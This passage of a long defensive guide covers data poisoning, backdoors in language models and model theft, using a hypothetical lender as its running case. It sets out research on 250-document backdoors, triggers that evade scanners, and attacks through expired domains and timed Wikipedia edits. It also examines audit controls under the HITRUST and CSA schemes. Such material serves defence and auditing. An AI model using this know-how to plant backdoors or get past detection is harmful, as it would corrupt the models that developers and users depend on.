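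Graf and colleagues also trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, became 19 percentage points more likely to prefer the favoured company. Clean fine-tuning reduced the shift to 2.6 points and removed more of the effect in large models than in small ones. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend: backdoors persisted better in larger models. The two teams planted different behaviours and used different training methods, so neither trend reliably predicts the result for an untested model.

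### Reading a sample of the data

The most obvious check is to have people read some of the data. Suppose a dataset holds 10 million documents, 250 of which are poisoned. A random document is clean with probability 0.999975, so a sample of 1,000 has a 1 − 0.999975^1000, or about 2.5%, chance of containing at least one poisoned document. For a 95% chance, reviewers would have to read about 120,000 documents. At one minute each, that takes 2,000 hours, roughly a year's work for one person.

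Whatever the dataset's size, reviewers have to read a random sample of about 1.2% of it to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 250 poisoned documents, because the fraction f that they read has to satisfy (1 − f)^250 = 0.05. A developer that collects ten times as much text therefore has to read ten times as much, while the attacker in the experiments of Souly and colleagues does not need more poisoned documents.

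Sampling is more useful to a company that only fine-tunes a model. If the lender adds 100,000 messages in a quarter and 250 are poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 has a 92% chance of including at least one poisoned message. A lender could feasibly read 1,000 messages every quarter.

These calculations assume that reviewers recognise every poisoned item. Few would overlook several hundred random tokens, but more would miss a polite message with an odd reference number. If the lender's reviewers recognised only one poisoned message in ten, the chance of finding any in a sample of 1,000 would fall from 92% to 22%. After finding one, the lender would still have to search the whole dataset for the others, using whatever features they shared.

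A signed review form proves little unless it states the size of the dataset, how the reviewers chose their sample and what they looked for. The reviewers' sample differs from an auditor's sample of dataset changes, which tests whether staff followed the procedure.

### What benchmarks miss

Testing the finished model takes less work than reading its training data, but standard tests may not detect the poison even when it has no trigger. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the tokens in The Pile, a popular training dataset, with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to make harmful medical errors, but on the benchmarks that developers routinely use for medical models, they scored as well as models trained on the clean data.

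Alber and colleagues then checked the models' answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. A program extracts the medical claims from an answer and flags any that it can't match to the graph. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines the share of harmful content caught with the share of flags that are correct, so these two figures imply that about one flag in five was a false alarm.

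This kind of screening needs a trusted list of facts. Medicine has one, at least for well-studied treatments, but the lender has no equivalent list of which messages next week will be fraudulent. It could instead test the fraud flag on old messages whose outcomes it knows. This would reveal a general decline in the flag's performance, but not a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the test set.

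### Outlier checks and source restrictions

Automated checks can cover a whole dataset. A typical outlier check gives each document a score, such as its perplexity or its distance from similar documents, and sets aside the most unusual ones. It should catch many of the gibberish documents that Souly and colleagues used, but it has much less to detect in the plain prose that Hu and colleagues planted, particularly when the trigger is an ordinary file path.

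Even a good check flags many clean documents. If it wrongly flags 1% of 10 million clean documents, reviewers will have 100,000 of them to look through, along with at most 250 poisoned ones. Developers usually delete flagged text without reading it, which discards some useful text and leaves no record of whether anyone was trying to poison the training data.

The attacker can also compensate for the check by planting more poisoned documents. To get 250 past it, the attacker must plant 2,500 if the check removes 90% of them, or 25,000 if it removes 99%. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters would need to catch nearly everything. That may overstate the problem for developers who use several defences in sequence, since each one multiplies the number of documents the attacker has to plant.

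A developer can also restrict the sources it uses. Graf and colleagues suggest stripping comments from web pages, giving less weight to sites where anyone can post without an account, and comparing versions of the same page over time to find newly added text. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the gibberish type of poison, but about two-thirds of the planted false claims survived.

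Restricting sources is easier to audit than filtering by content, because an auditor can compare a list of approved sources with the sources in the dataset. But outsiders may still be able to change the text of a well-known source. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia.

The lender can't exclude its customers, because it wants to train on their messages. It could cap the number of training messages from any one sender, leave out senders who never became customers, and hold new messages back for a few weeks until some of the frauds have been discovered. An attacker could still use many accounts, as the distillers did, but the lender checks every borrower's identity, which makes each extra account harder to set up.

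### Scanning the finished model

Some defences look for the backdoor in the model itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes one such scanner, which Microsoft published in February 2026. It relies on backdoored models tending to memorise the examples that poisoned them.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that first prompts the model with the special markers that structure a chat. This can make the model repeat fragments of its poisoned training data, including the trigger. The scanner then picks out suspicious strings from these fragments and tests each one in prompts. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt, and it makes the output much less varied, because the model switches to the attacker's chosen response. The scanner ranks the candidates by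 how strongly they produce these effects. It doesn't have to recover the trigger's exact wording, because part of a trigger often works as well.

Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that it found 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is a good detection rate for a tool that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger. But 13 clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still clear all 13 about a quarter of the time.

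The scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner has more trouble with varied outputs, such as insecure code that differs each time, and may miss some other types of backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model whose trigger was not a particular string but a manner of writing that showed an obsession with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor.

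Triggers that depend on meaning seem to be hard to find even when the investigator already knows what the backdoor does. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed this knowledge and searched only for the trigger. Their methods recovered it in models with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

A scan also requires the weights. The lender has them and can scan both the model it downloaded and each version it fine-tunes, but a company that rents a model through an API can't. According to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*, a flagged model is usually discarded because the scanner detects backdoors but doesn't remove them. An auditor should expect a report that gives the scanner's version, the checksum of the scanned weights, the candidates it found and the decision made about each. A clean report is evidence against the kinds of backdoor the scanner can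 find.

Since nobody can guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run, for example by asking a person to approve risky ones. The lender could similarly keep a second fraud check that doesn't depend on the model, at least for large transactions.

### Going back to a clean copy

Further training on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor from a poisoned model. Souly and colleagues found that clean training slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and that the speed varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data. In a study by Hu and colleagues, backdoors survived three further stages of clean training.

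A safer repair is to return to a copy of the model from before the poisoned data arrived, remove that data and train again. If the lender discovers in November that someone sent poisoned messages in June, it can take the version from the spring, delete the messages and repeat the later rounds of fine-tuning. If it restored the old model without cleaning the dataset, the next quarterly run would train on the poisoned messages again.

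The lender has to prepare for this in advance, because it needs the old weights, the exact dataset for each round and a reliable date for the first poisoned message. An auditor can test these preparations by asking the engineers to rebuild last year's model from the archive. If the poison was already in the model the lender downloaded, however, only the developer could retrain it, probably at great expense, and the lender would have to choose another model.

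| Defence | Most useful against | Main gap | Evidence for an auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random reading | Frequent or obvious poison in small datasets | Rare or natural-looking documents | Sample size, selection method, findings |
| Outlier check | Gibberish and repeated strings | Poison written as ordinary prose | Threshold, number flagged, tests with planted samples |
| Source restriction | Text from anonymous or open websites | Trusted sources that outsiders can edit | Approved list compared with actual contents |
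| Backdoor scan | Fixed triggers with fixed responses | Triggers based on meaning; models behind an API | Scan report tied to a checksum |
| Retraining from an earlier copy | Poison with a known date of arrival | Poison already in the earlier copy | A successful rebuild from the archive |

### Links and hashes

Hashes establish whether the data has changed, unlike the defences so far, which concern what it contains. A cryptographic hash is a checksum for which nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same value, so it can detect deliberate tampering as well as accidental changes. SHA-256, a common standard, turns a file of any size into 64 hexadecimal characters.

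The way researchers share large datasets shows why hashes are needed. Many image collections are too big to distribute, or raise copyright problems, so their publishers release a list of web links and each user downloads the images. Whoever controls a linked address can change what is there. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues showed that an attacker could buy expired domains on such a list and, without any change to the list itself, serve poisoned images to everyone who downloaded the dataset afterwards.

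If the publisher adds a hash for each image, the user can recalculate it after downloading and discard any image that doesn't match. This also discards images that have changed harmlessly. If a website resizes its pictures or saves them in a new format, their hashes change and the user loses them.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues also described an attack that hashes can't stop. Wikipedia releases copies of its text at predictable times, so an attacker can time a malicious edit to be copied before editors undo it. Anyone who hashes the copy afterwards will record the poisoned version as the correct one.

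### What a valid signature proves

A hash is useful only if the attacker can't replace it along with the file. Organisations therefore sign their hashes. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key, with which anyone can check that the signature came from the private key and that the signed text is unaltered. At the lender, the procedure might look like this:

1. On 1 July an engineer freezes the training data for the quarter, 40 files containing 400,000 messages. A program calculates the hash of each file and writes all 40 into a list called a manifest.
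2. The engineer signs the manifest with the lender's private key.
3. Before training starts, the training system checks the signature, recalculates the 40 hashes and compares them with the manifest. It stops if anything differs or if a file is missing or extra.
4. The system stores the result of the check together with the hash of the model it trains.

A valid signature at step 3 proves that the files are the ones the engineer signed. If an intruder altered a message on 3 July, its file would no longer match the manifest, and if the intruder altered the manifest too, the signature would fail. The signature also shows whose key was used, but not who used it. An intruder who had copied the private key could sign a poisoned dataset that would pass every check.

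Suppose instead that the poisoned messages arrived through the contact form on 12 June. They were already in the files when the engineer calculated the hashes, so the signature is valid and the model is trained on the poisoned messages. The engineer may not have read any of them. The signature also doesn't prove that the system trained the model on these files, so the lender needs the record from step 4. An auditor can test the procedure by changing one character in a copy of the data and confirming that the training system does not start.

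The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a specification in 2025 that applies the same method to models. It puts the hashes of a model's many files, including the weights, settings and vocabulary, in one manifest and keeps the signature in a separate file, so signing does not change the model. A developer can sign with its own key, with a certificate or through Sigstore, a free service that ties each signature to an online identity and records it in a public log. If the owner of an identity checks the log, it is harder for someone who steals that identity to sign with it unnoticed.

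With such a signature, the lender could confirm that the model it downloaded is the one the developer released. But if the developer had unknowingly trained the model on poisoned web pages, the backdoored model would still have a valid signature.

### Bills of materials and provenance records

An AI bill of materials lists what went into a model, such as the base model, datasets and software libraries, with their versions and suppliers. SPDX and CycloneDX, two established software inventory formats, now have fields for models and datasets. The list is most useful when a component is found to be compromised. For example, if a publisher announces that a dataset was poisoned, a company with complete lists can quickly find every model that used it.

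The list's usefulness depends on its level of detail. An entry for "Common Crawl" covers billions of pages and makes it no easier to find 250 poisoned ones among them. A bill of materials is also normally the supplier's own statement, and a signature on it establishes only who made the statement. Auditors can check it against the training system's records of the files it opened, if the supplier will share those records.

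In May 2025 the NSA, CISA and FBI, with partner agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, published *AI Data Security*, which recommends several of these measures together. *AI Data Security* advises organisations to track where data came from, verify it with hashes, and sign the original dataset. Whoever makes a later revision should sign that revision, and the history should be kept in an append-only log. The guide also covers attacks that exploit expired domains and the timing of Wikipedia snapshots. It gives few numbers, so organisations that adopt it still have to set their own thresholds. The dataset checks in HITRUST's AI security certification are one attempt to turn such advice into a requirement.

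The most useful provenance records for the lender would cover each message separately, listing the sender's account, the arrival time, any label changes and the model versions trained on it. An auditor could then pick a message from the training set and trace it to the original email. These records would not have identified the June messages as poisoned when they arrived. But once a fraud investigator connected one of them to a suspicious account, the lender could find and delete everything else from that account, and would know which models to replace. If the records listed only "contact form export, June", the lender would have to discard the whole month's messages.

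## The HITRUST AI Security Certification

HITRUST, a Texas company long associated with healthcare compliance, has offered a security certification for AI systems since late 2024. The certification's requirements are part of the HITRUST CSF, the company's catalogue of security controls. HITRUST writes the requirements, accredits the firms that test them, reviews a sample of each firm's findings, issues the certificate and charges for the report.

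An organisation can take the AI assessment only alongside one of HITRUST's general security assessments, the e1, the i1 or the more demanding r2. HITRUST's *Up to 44 added requirements* lists 44 requirements for the e1 itself and 182 for the i1, although *HITRUST® January Quarterly 2026 Newsletter* (2026), from the assessment firm Crowe, puts the e1 at 43 since version 11.7. HITRUST's announcement of the scheme (2024) calls the AI assessment ai1 when it accompanies an e1 or i1, and ai2 when it accompanies an r2. An organisation must pass the general assessment to get the AI certificate, which lasts one year with an e1 or i1 and two years with an r2.

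HITRUST certifies only deployed systems, and only for the organisation that provides them. The hypothetical lender qualifies because it runs its model and sells access to it. A developer that publishes a model without running it does not qualify, and neither does a company whose staff only use someone else's chatbot.

### From 13 threats to 44 requirements

To decide what the certificate should cover, HITRUST compared 22 publications on AI threats from software companies and from bodies such as OWASP, NIST and the EU's cybersecurity agency. It left out threats that did not concern the security of deployed systems and threats that arise from simply using AI. Of the 13 remaining threats, five concern theft or poisoning: model extraction and theft, data poisoning, model poisoning, compromised third-party training datasets, and compromised third-party models or code. HITRUST treats weight theft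 and extraction as one threat, though the evidence for them is in different logs.

HITRUST then searched 21 publications for recommended countermeasures. It dropped those that address ordinary IT threats, since the general assessments already cover them, and turned the rest into 44 requirement statements. A requirement statement is a sentence or two with numbered parts, called evaluative elements, which an assessor checks one by one.

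Many of the 44 requirements resemble the controls in the preceding sections. HITRUST's specification includes restricting access to models, encrypting them in storage, limiting query rates and logging inputs and outputs. It also includes measures against poisoning, such as verifying the origin and integrity of data and models, keeping a catalogue of trusted data sources and watching for suspicious changes. HITRUST's breakdowns by topic disagree, so assessors should cite requirements by code. The specification lists three requirements under "model robustness" and another HITRUST page gives five, though both breakdowns add up to 44.

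### Which requirements apply

When an organisation adds the AI assessment, it answers three questions about its systems in HITRUST's online tool, which then removes requirements that don't apply. Three requirements that deal directly with a model's outputs and training data show this effect. The second also covers retrieval, in which a system looks up documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers.

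| Requirement | Evaluative elements | When it applies | Example test of implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarser outputs (07.10mAISecOrganizational.3) | 1. Reduce the precision of outputs. 2. Reduce their specificity. | The organisation used confidential or sensitive data for training, tuning or retrieval, or the model's architecture is confidential | Review the model to ensure that outputs are less precise and specific |
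| Data check (07.10bAISecSystem.2) | Before use, check data for 1. training, 2. fine-tuning and 3. retrieval for suspicious values or patterns. 4. Remove what the check identifies. | The system uses a model that learns from data, generative or not | Review the system to ensure that the checks take place, and confirm the removals |
| Training-data evaluation (17.03bAISecOrganizational.3) | 1. Document an evaluation of the need for extra measures. 2. Repeat it at least every six months. 3. Revisit it after security incidents. 4. Implement the measures it finds necessary. | The system includes a non-generative machine-learning model | Inspect the documents, their dates and the resulting measures |

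The lender fine-tuned a generative model on customers' messages, so it must meet the output requirement and the data check but not the training-data evaluation. If it moved fraud detection to a separate logistic regression, all three would apply. An expert system made of hand-written rules would need no data check, because nobody trains it.

The conditions for the output requirement depend on whether the model contains secrets, not on its value to a thief. Suppose a company spends millions training a translation model on public documents, using a published architecture. The model meets neither condition, so the requirement is left out of the company's assessment, although a rival would gain as much from extracting this model as from extracting one trained on private letters.

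### The version behind a certificate

HITRUST published these requirements with version 11.4.0 of the CSF. Version 11.8.0, available since 8 May 2026, added a mapping to OWASP's 2025 list of risks to language model applications. In its advisory on that release, HITRUST (2026) quotes new wording for two general requirements, on transporting storage media and checking suppliers. It also mentions merging overlapping requirements but does not list which ones.

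Version 11.9 followed in October. *HITRUST adds AI security tools & third-party risk updates* (Catugal, 2026) reports that it has 55 AI requirements, up from 44, and new coverage of AI agents, but does not give the text of the requirements. An organisation preparing for an assessment therefore has to compare the wording in the table with version 11.9.

Two certificates issued in the same month may also be based on different versions of the HITRUST CSF. According to *HITRUST CSF v11.8.0 Adds AI And Compliance Mappings* (2026) by Bright Defense, which sells preparation for these assessments, new e1 and i1 assessments had to use version 11.8.0 once it was released, but an r2 assessment could use any version 11 release still available. A client comparing two suppliers should check which version each assessment used.

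### Coarser outputs

Precision here means how finely a number is reported, such as a fraud score of 0.8731 instead of 0.9. Specificity means how narrow the categories are. HITRUST suggests limiting the "output class ontology", the set of labels a model can return. If the lender's model sorts messages into 60 subjects, its API could report 12 broader ones.

HITRUST sets no level for either. A lender that cut its scores from eight decimal places to six would have reduced their precision, as required. But an attacker could still solve for the parameters of a logistic regression almost as accurately as before, because at a score of about 0.2, six decimal places give the log-odds to within about 0.000003. An assessor could object that this defeats the stated purpose of limiting extraction but, with no required figure to cite, would need to know how the attack works.

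The example test doesn't help with this, since it largely repeats the requirement and adds the word "review". It also directs the assessor to the model, but rounding usually happens in the software around the model, and HITRUST assigns the control to the application layer. It would be more useful to send messages through the API and compare the scores in the replies with those in the model's internal log. The assessor would have to do this for every route clients can use to reach the model, since an older version of the API may still return unrounded scores.

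The requirement is hard to apply to the lender's drafted replies because a paragraph of text has no confidence score to round or list of labels to shorten. HITRUST does not exempt generative models, so the lender and its assessor would have to agree on an interpretation, perhaps that the API must withhold the probabilities of individual words.

### Checks for poisoned samples

For the data check, HITRUST accepts statistical methods, manual inspection or automated means. It doesn't specify how much of the data to inspect, what counts as suspicious or what share of poisoned samples a check should catch.

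Two very different checks could therefore satisfy the same wording. If 250 of the lender's 100,000 new messages are poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 will very probably include at least one, but a sample of ten has only about a 2.5% chance. Checking either sample is a manual inspection before use, so an assessor who considers ten messages too few can rely only on professional judgement, and another assessor may disagree.

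The example test again follows the requirement closely. The assessor confirms that someone checks the data and removes the anomalies found. If the check finds nothing, the assessor has no removals to confirm and cannot tell whether the dataset is clean or the check is ineffective.

HITRUST is stricter once a check finds something, because the fourth element requires the organisation to remove it. Read literally, this doesn't allow a reviewer to examine a flagged message and keep it. That could harm the lender, because frauds are often unusual messages. A check that removed the most unusual 1% of 100,000 messages would delete 1,000, possibly including the examples that teach the model to recognise new kinds of fraud. The sensible reading is that removal applies to entries that remain suspicious after review, and the lender should write that interpretation into its procedure before the assessor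 arrives. It should also keep the removed messages in a separate store, since an assessor can't examine deleted messages.

### An evaluation every six months

The training-data evaluation is the only one of the three requirements that includes a number. HITRUST gives two examples of extra measures an organisation should consider. Adversarial training adds deliberately misleading examples, correctly labelled, to the training data. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to the data so that small, malicious changes have less influence on the result. The measures are meant to make models more resistant to poisoning and to evasion, in which an attacker crafts an input that a finished model will misjudge.

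An organisation has to consider such measures, but it doesn't have to adopt any. A company with a spam filter could write in January that it had considered adversarial training and found it unnecessary, and write the same in July. If there has been no incident and the evaluation calls for no measures, the assessor only has to check that both documents exist and that the interval between them is right. This makes the requirement easy to audit, but the result depends on reasoning that the example test does not require the assessor to question. An assessor could go further and ask what experiment or data supports the conclusion.

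HITRUST limits the requirement to non-generative models without giving a reason. The reason may be that researchers developed both example techniques largely for classifiers. The limit exempts language models, in which Souly and colleagues planted backdoors with 250 documents. Developers of these models still have to pass the data check, but this requirement does not make them consider whether their training needs further protection.

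### Five levels and one score

The example tests in the table concern only one of five levels that HITRUST's assessors examine. The scoring rubric, in the edition by HITRUST (2023), defines them roughly as follows:

- **Policy:** management has made the requirement mandatory.
- **Procedure:** instructions explain how to carry it out, in enough detail for a qualified person to follow.
- **Implemented:** the control is in place on the systems within the assessment.
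- **Measured:** someone regularly measures how the control performs.
- **Managed:** the organisation tracks the problems it finds and decides what to do about them.

The assessor rates each level by combining the share of evaluative elements the organisation has in place with their strength. Each rating earns 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the available points. An unwritten policy earns at most 25%, even if everyone follows it. *HITRUST scoring 101*, by the advisory firm Wipfli, gives the levels' weights as 15% for policy, 20% for procedure, 40% for implementation, 10% for measurement and 15% for management.

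Suppose the lender takes the ai2 assessment. Its API rounds every fraud score to one decimal place but still returns all 60 subjects, so the lender has implemented one of the two elements of the output requirement.

| Level | Finding at the lender | Rating | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Written, covers both elements | 100% | 15 of 15 |
| Procedure | Written, covers only rounding | 50% | 10 of 20 |
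| Implemented | Rounding on all systems, no broader categories | 50% | 20 of 40 |
| Measured | No measurement | 0% | 0 of 10 |
| Managed | No credit without measurement | 0% | 0 of 15 |
| **Total** | | | **45 of 100** |

If the lender merged its categories and documented how, the score would rise to 75. To pass the ai2, an organisation needs an average of 62 across all the AI requirements that apply, so it can pass without measuring whether any of its AI controls work. The ai1 is shorter but has a pass mark of 83, which would be odd if assessors scored both in the same way, so it presumably uses a different scale.

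Because the pass mark is an average, good scores can offset missing controls. If 25 of 30 requirements score 75 and the other five score zero, the average is 62.5. On this criterion alone, the lender could let its model return full-precision scores, never check its training data, omit three other controls and still pass. HITRUST has separate rules on gaps and corrective action plans. To see which requirements scored badly, a client needs more detail than the certification letter provides.

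Effectiveness could affect the score at the measurement level. HITRUST's example for the data check refers to tests or audits of the control's effectiveness. The lender might plant 100 artificial fraud messages in each quarter's data and aim to catch at least 80. HITRUST defines a metric as a measurement with a target, tracked over time. A metric can earn 75% of the points for measurement if the team responsible for the check produces it, and all of them if someone independent does. The difference is only 2.5 points out of 100, which is little incentive to pay for an independent test. But measurement also makes the 15 points for management available.

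The minimum samples are small. For a quarterly control, the assessor has to test two quarters. If the lender skipped one of its four data checks in a year, testing two quarters at random would miss the gap half the time. For an automated control such as rounding, one test is enough if the assessor examines both the setting and its result. A new control needs to run for only 90 days before testing, although a certificate attached to an r2 lasts two years. After the first year, the assessor rechecks a sample of the requirements.

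### Inheriting a supplier's controls

HITRUST lets a company count some of a certified supplier's controls towards its own assessment, and calls this inheritance. Inheritance is common for general security controls. Microsoft Azure says its customers can inherit up to 75% of the applicable controls without further testing by an external assessor, and that it has reviewed more than 23,450 inheritance requests. HITRUST puts the possible share at 85% for health companies that use a certified cloud provider. Both percentages come from organisations that benefit when customers use the scheme.

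A company can also inherit the data check entirely from its supplier. HITRUST's specification describes a company that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, without fine-tuning it, to build a tool for analysing customer reviews. That company would probably want to inherit the security of the training data from OpenAI. This is reasonable because the company has never seen that data and could not check it. But its assessor then has no poisoning check to test, and the supplier's own score depends on the same open-ended wording. If the supplier reads too few documents, the weakness passes to every customer that inherits the control.

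The lender, by contrast, downloaded its model. A developer that only publishes weights can't hold the certificate, so the lender may have no score to inherit for the original training. If the developer also sells access to the model as a service, it could get that service certified, but the lender would have to show that both versions came from the same training data. Either way, the lender is responsible for its own fine-tuning.

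HITRUST also lets an organisation leave requirements that a supplier performs out of an e1 or i1 assessment, but not out of an r2. A client reading an ai1 report should therefore check for such exclusions before assuming that anyone examined the training data.

### The case for open wording

A uniform method would not suit every organisation, because a company with 5,000 training examples can read them all and a developer with billions of documents can't. HITRUST argues for tailoring on similar grounds, and describes its aim as managing risk rather than achieving absolute security.

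A fixed threshold could also become obsolete. If HITRUST had set one when it launched the certificate in 2024, it might well have chosen a percentage of the training data, and the 250-document experiment would have undermined it a year later. If HITRUST required a detection rate instead, the organisation would have to supply the test samples, so it could plant only obvious gibberish and report that it caught everything.

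These are good reasons not to prescribe one method, but HITRUST could still require each applicant to state its own and to record how much data it checks, what it treats as suspicious, and how many planted samples of each kind it caught. Assessors would then have specific claims to test, and clients could compare suppliers.

In its press release *The Cybersecurity Trust Crisis* (2026), HITRUST argues that frameworks which let organisations define their own controls produce inconsistent coverage, and contrasts them with its own "prescriptive requirements". But HITRUST's data check also leaves the most important choices to the applicant. Users of the CSF have asked for more precision elsewhere in it. According to HITRUST, commenters in a 2026 consultation on how organisations handle software vulnerabilities and related risks wanted clearer wording and more guidance on testing.

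### What the published figures measure

Certified companies describe the AI certificate in broad terms. Andesite (2026), a security software company that added the certificate to an e1, says it validates the protection of the company's AI systems against data poisoning, among other threats. Andesite also says it does not train its AI on customers' data, so whoever trained the underlying models may be responsible for much of the relevant protection. HDAI has announced an AI certificate attached to an r2.

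HITRUST (2026) claims in a press release on the first quarter of 2026 that the certificate covered over 97% of the adversarial AI techniques HITRUST observed. A technique appears to count as covered if at least one requirement addresses it. The data check would therefore count as covering poisoning whether a company read ten messages or 10,000.

HITRUST also reports that 99.62% of its certified environments did not report a breach in 2025, and compares this with surveys in which more than 40% of organisations reported one. HITRUST sells the certificates and compiled the figure itself. The comparison is also weak because a certified environment may be only part of an organisation, and the press release does not give the period the surveys covered. Organisations that pay for certification may also have already had better security.

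The 99.62% covers all of HITRUST's certificates, with no separate figure for AI. It also depends on organisations noticing a breach and reporting it. If a client distilled the lender's model through a valid account, the lender might never find out, and would have no breach to report.

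## The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry body that publishes security guidance for cloud services, gives auditors a list of steps for each control in its AI Controls Matrix. HITRUST's example tests, by contrast, mostly repeat the requirements they belong to. According to *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026), the June 2026 version has 247 control objectives in 18 domains, up from 243 objectives in the 2025 original. The matrix includes CSA's existing controls for cloud services, so it also covers things like data centres and staff laptops.

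According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, CSA maps the controls to nine categories of threat. Data poisoning and model theft are separate categories, as they were in the Cloud Security Alliance's (2024) taxonomy of threats to language models. An organisation can therefore filter the matrix for controls linked to either threat. A link means that CSA considers the control relevant to the threat, but does not show how much the control reduces it.

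### Five roles in the supply chain

CSA writes separate guidance for five kinds of organisation. Model providers develop, train and distribute models. Application providers build products on those models, and AI customers use the products. Cloud service providers run the underlying infrastructure. Orchestrated service providers combine models with other components into services that applications can call.

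The division helps when a company deploys a model whose training data it has never seen. Suppose a retailer builds a help desk on a rented model. With a single list of controls for everybody, the retailer's auditor would have to record a missing poisoning check as a failure, or mark it "not applicable" and leave nobody responsible for it. CSA uses the same wording of the control for every role but changes what the auditor does for each.

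MDS-01, for example, requires an organisation to secure its training pipeline and keep the measures up to date. Its auditor follows the steps in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) or *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026).

| Organisation | What the auditor examines under MDS-01 |
|---|---|
| Model provider | Approved procedures for the whole pipeline, the code, data handling and training infrastructure; interviews with staff |
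| Application provider using a finished model | Contracts, certificates and audit reports about the supplier's training; the security of the provider's own application |
| Application provider that fine-tunes a model | The fine-tuning code, infrastructure and data, including the data's source and access controls; measures against poisoning; checks on the base model's supplier |

The retailer's auditor therefore looks for evidence that the retailer investigated its supplier. Under STA-05, the supplier must record which of the matrix's controls it operates itself, which it inherits from its own suppliers and which it leaves to customers. That record should show if nobody has taken on the poisoning checks. Under STA-04, the supplier must also give customers guidance on risks that include the provenance of training data.

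The arrangement depends on what the supplier discloses. CSA does not specify what an audit report must contain, so the retailer could meet its duty by collecting a report that does not cover data poisoning. As with inheritance under HITRUST, a weak check at the supplier becomes a weakness for every company that relies on it.

The hypothetical lender fits two of the roles. CSA's definition of a model provider includes organisations that fine-tune and distribute models, but its guidance for application providers also includes a fine-tuning scenario. The choice of role affects the audit because a model provider has to sign all its models, whereas an application provider's steps mainly concern checking signatures from upstream. Other firms rely on the lender's model, so its auditor should use the model provider's guidance and add the application provider's steps for the model the lender downloaded.

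### Listing and testing the models

AIS-04 requires a secure development process. After interviewing staff and reading the policies, the auditor uses the provider's model registry and experiment-tracking system to obtain a list of every model the provider developed or modified during the audit period. The auditor then checks whether the list is complete by comparing it with training job logs, model design repositories and deployment systems.

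Suppose the lender's registry lists four quarterly models, but its training server completed seven jobs. The other three may be abandoned experiments whose weights are still on the server, where an intruder could copy them. An auditor who sampled only from the registry could not select them. Even the full comparison would miss a model an engineer trained on a privately rented machine, though the company's cloud bills might reveal it.

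The auditor then picks a "representative sample" of models and looks for evidence that each went through the required process. CSA doesn't specify the sample's size. The evidence includes a threat model (a written analysis of likely attacks), vulnerability scans, records of fixes and the results of adversarial tests, in which testers imitate an attacker. The auditor also checks that the provider signs its weights and validates them before deployment. The lender's auditor could examine all seven models.

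Under AIS-05, the auditor confirms that adversarial testing takes place and that the provider deals with the findings. CSA gives evasion, extraction, poisoning and misuse only as examples, so a provider that had tested for evasion alone could argue that it complied.

The Cloud Security Alliance also doesn't specify how many queries an extraction test should use or how many poisoned samples a poisoning test should include. The lender could give a tester an ordinary client key, allow 5,000 requests a day for a month, and measure how often the copied model agrees with the original on new messages. It could also plant 250 messages with a trigger in a copy of its dataset, fine-tune a model on that dataset, and test for the backdoor. A test with 50 queries and two planted messages would produce a similar-looking report, so the auditor needs to record the number of queries and planted messages along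 with the result.

Under TVM-07, independent outsiders carry out penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break in. CSA's examples of attacks on models for this control include extraction but not poisoning, so the lender could pay for an independent test that didn't cover its training data.

### Logging both threats

LOG-07 requires the organisation to decide which events it logs and to review that decision at least once a year, or when the threats change. The auditor checks that the reviews consider model theft and data poisoning, among other threats, and that the logs record access to datasets and weights. The auditor could test the logging by asking an engineer to copy a weights file and then looking for the log entry.

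Under LOG-09, each log record should give the type of event, the time, the actor and the source. CSA lists attempts at unauthorised access, detected poisoning and the extraction of model parameters as events worth recording. The auditor samples training and access records for completeness and looks for signs of tampering.

LOG-15 and LOG-16 extend logging to every model input and output. The lender would currently fail LOG-15 because its gateway records only the requests it refuses. If the lender logged the rest, the auditor would expect it to encrypt the clients' correspondence in the log.

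Logs are better evidence about weight theft than about poisoning. A storage system can automatically record every read of a file, but a "poisoning detected" entry appears only after some other control has detected it.

### Controls on training data

Three controls in the data security and privacy domain deal with poisoning and provenance.

**DSP-20 (data provenance and transparency)** requires the organisation to document and trace its data sources, and to make them available where legally required. The auditor checks that the documentation gives the origin, type and format of every source, shows how data flowed into the model, and records each transformation. The evidence includes a data dictionary, provenance records, processing logs and a version history that connects datasets to models.

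The steps don't specify how narrowly a provider must define a "source", so the lender could argue that an entry as broad as "contact form export, June" was enough.

**DSP-21, data poisoning prevention and detection.** The organisation must prevent poisoning and "continuously detect such". Ten steps for the auditor cover the following:

- validation of data sources;
- quality checks that remove corrupted, biased or suspicious data before training;
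- automated monitoring for anomalies and tampering, from collection through to training;
- training methods that make the model more resistant;
- access controls and encryption;
- an incident response plan that covers poisoning, and staff training.

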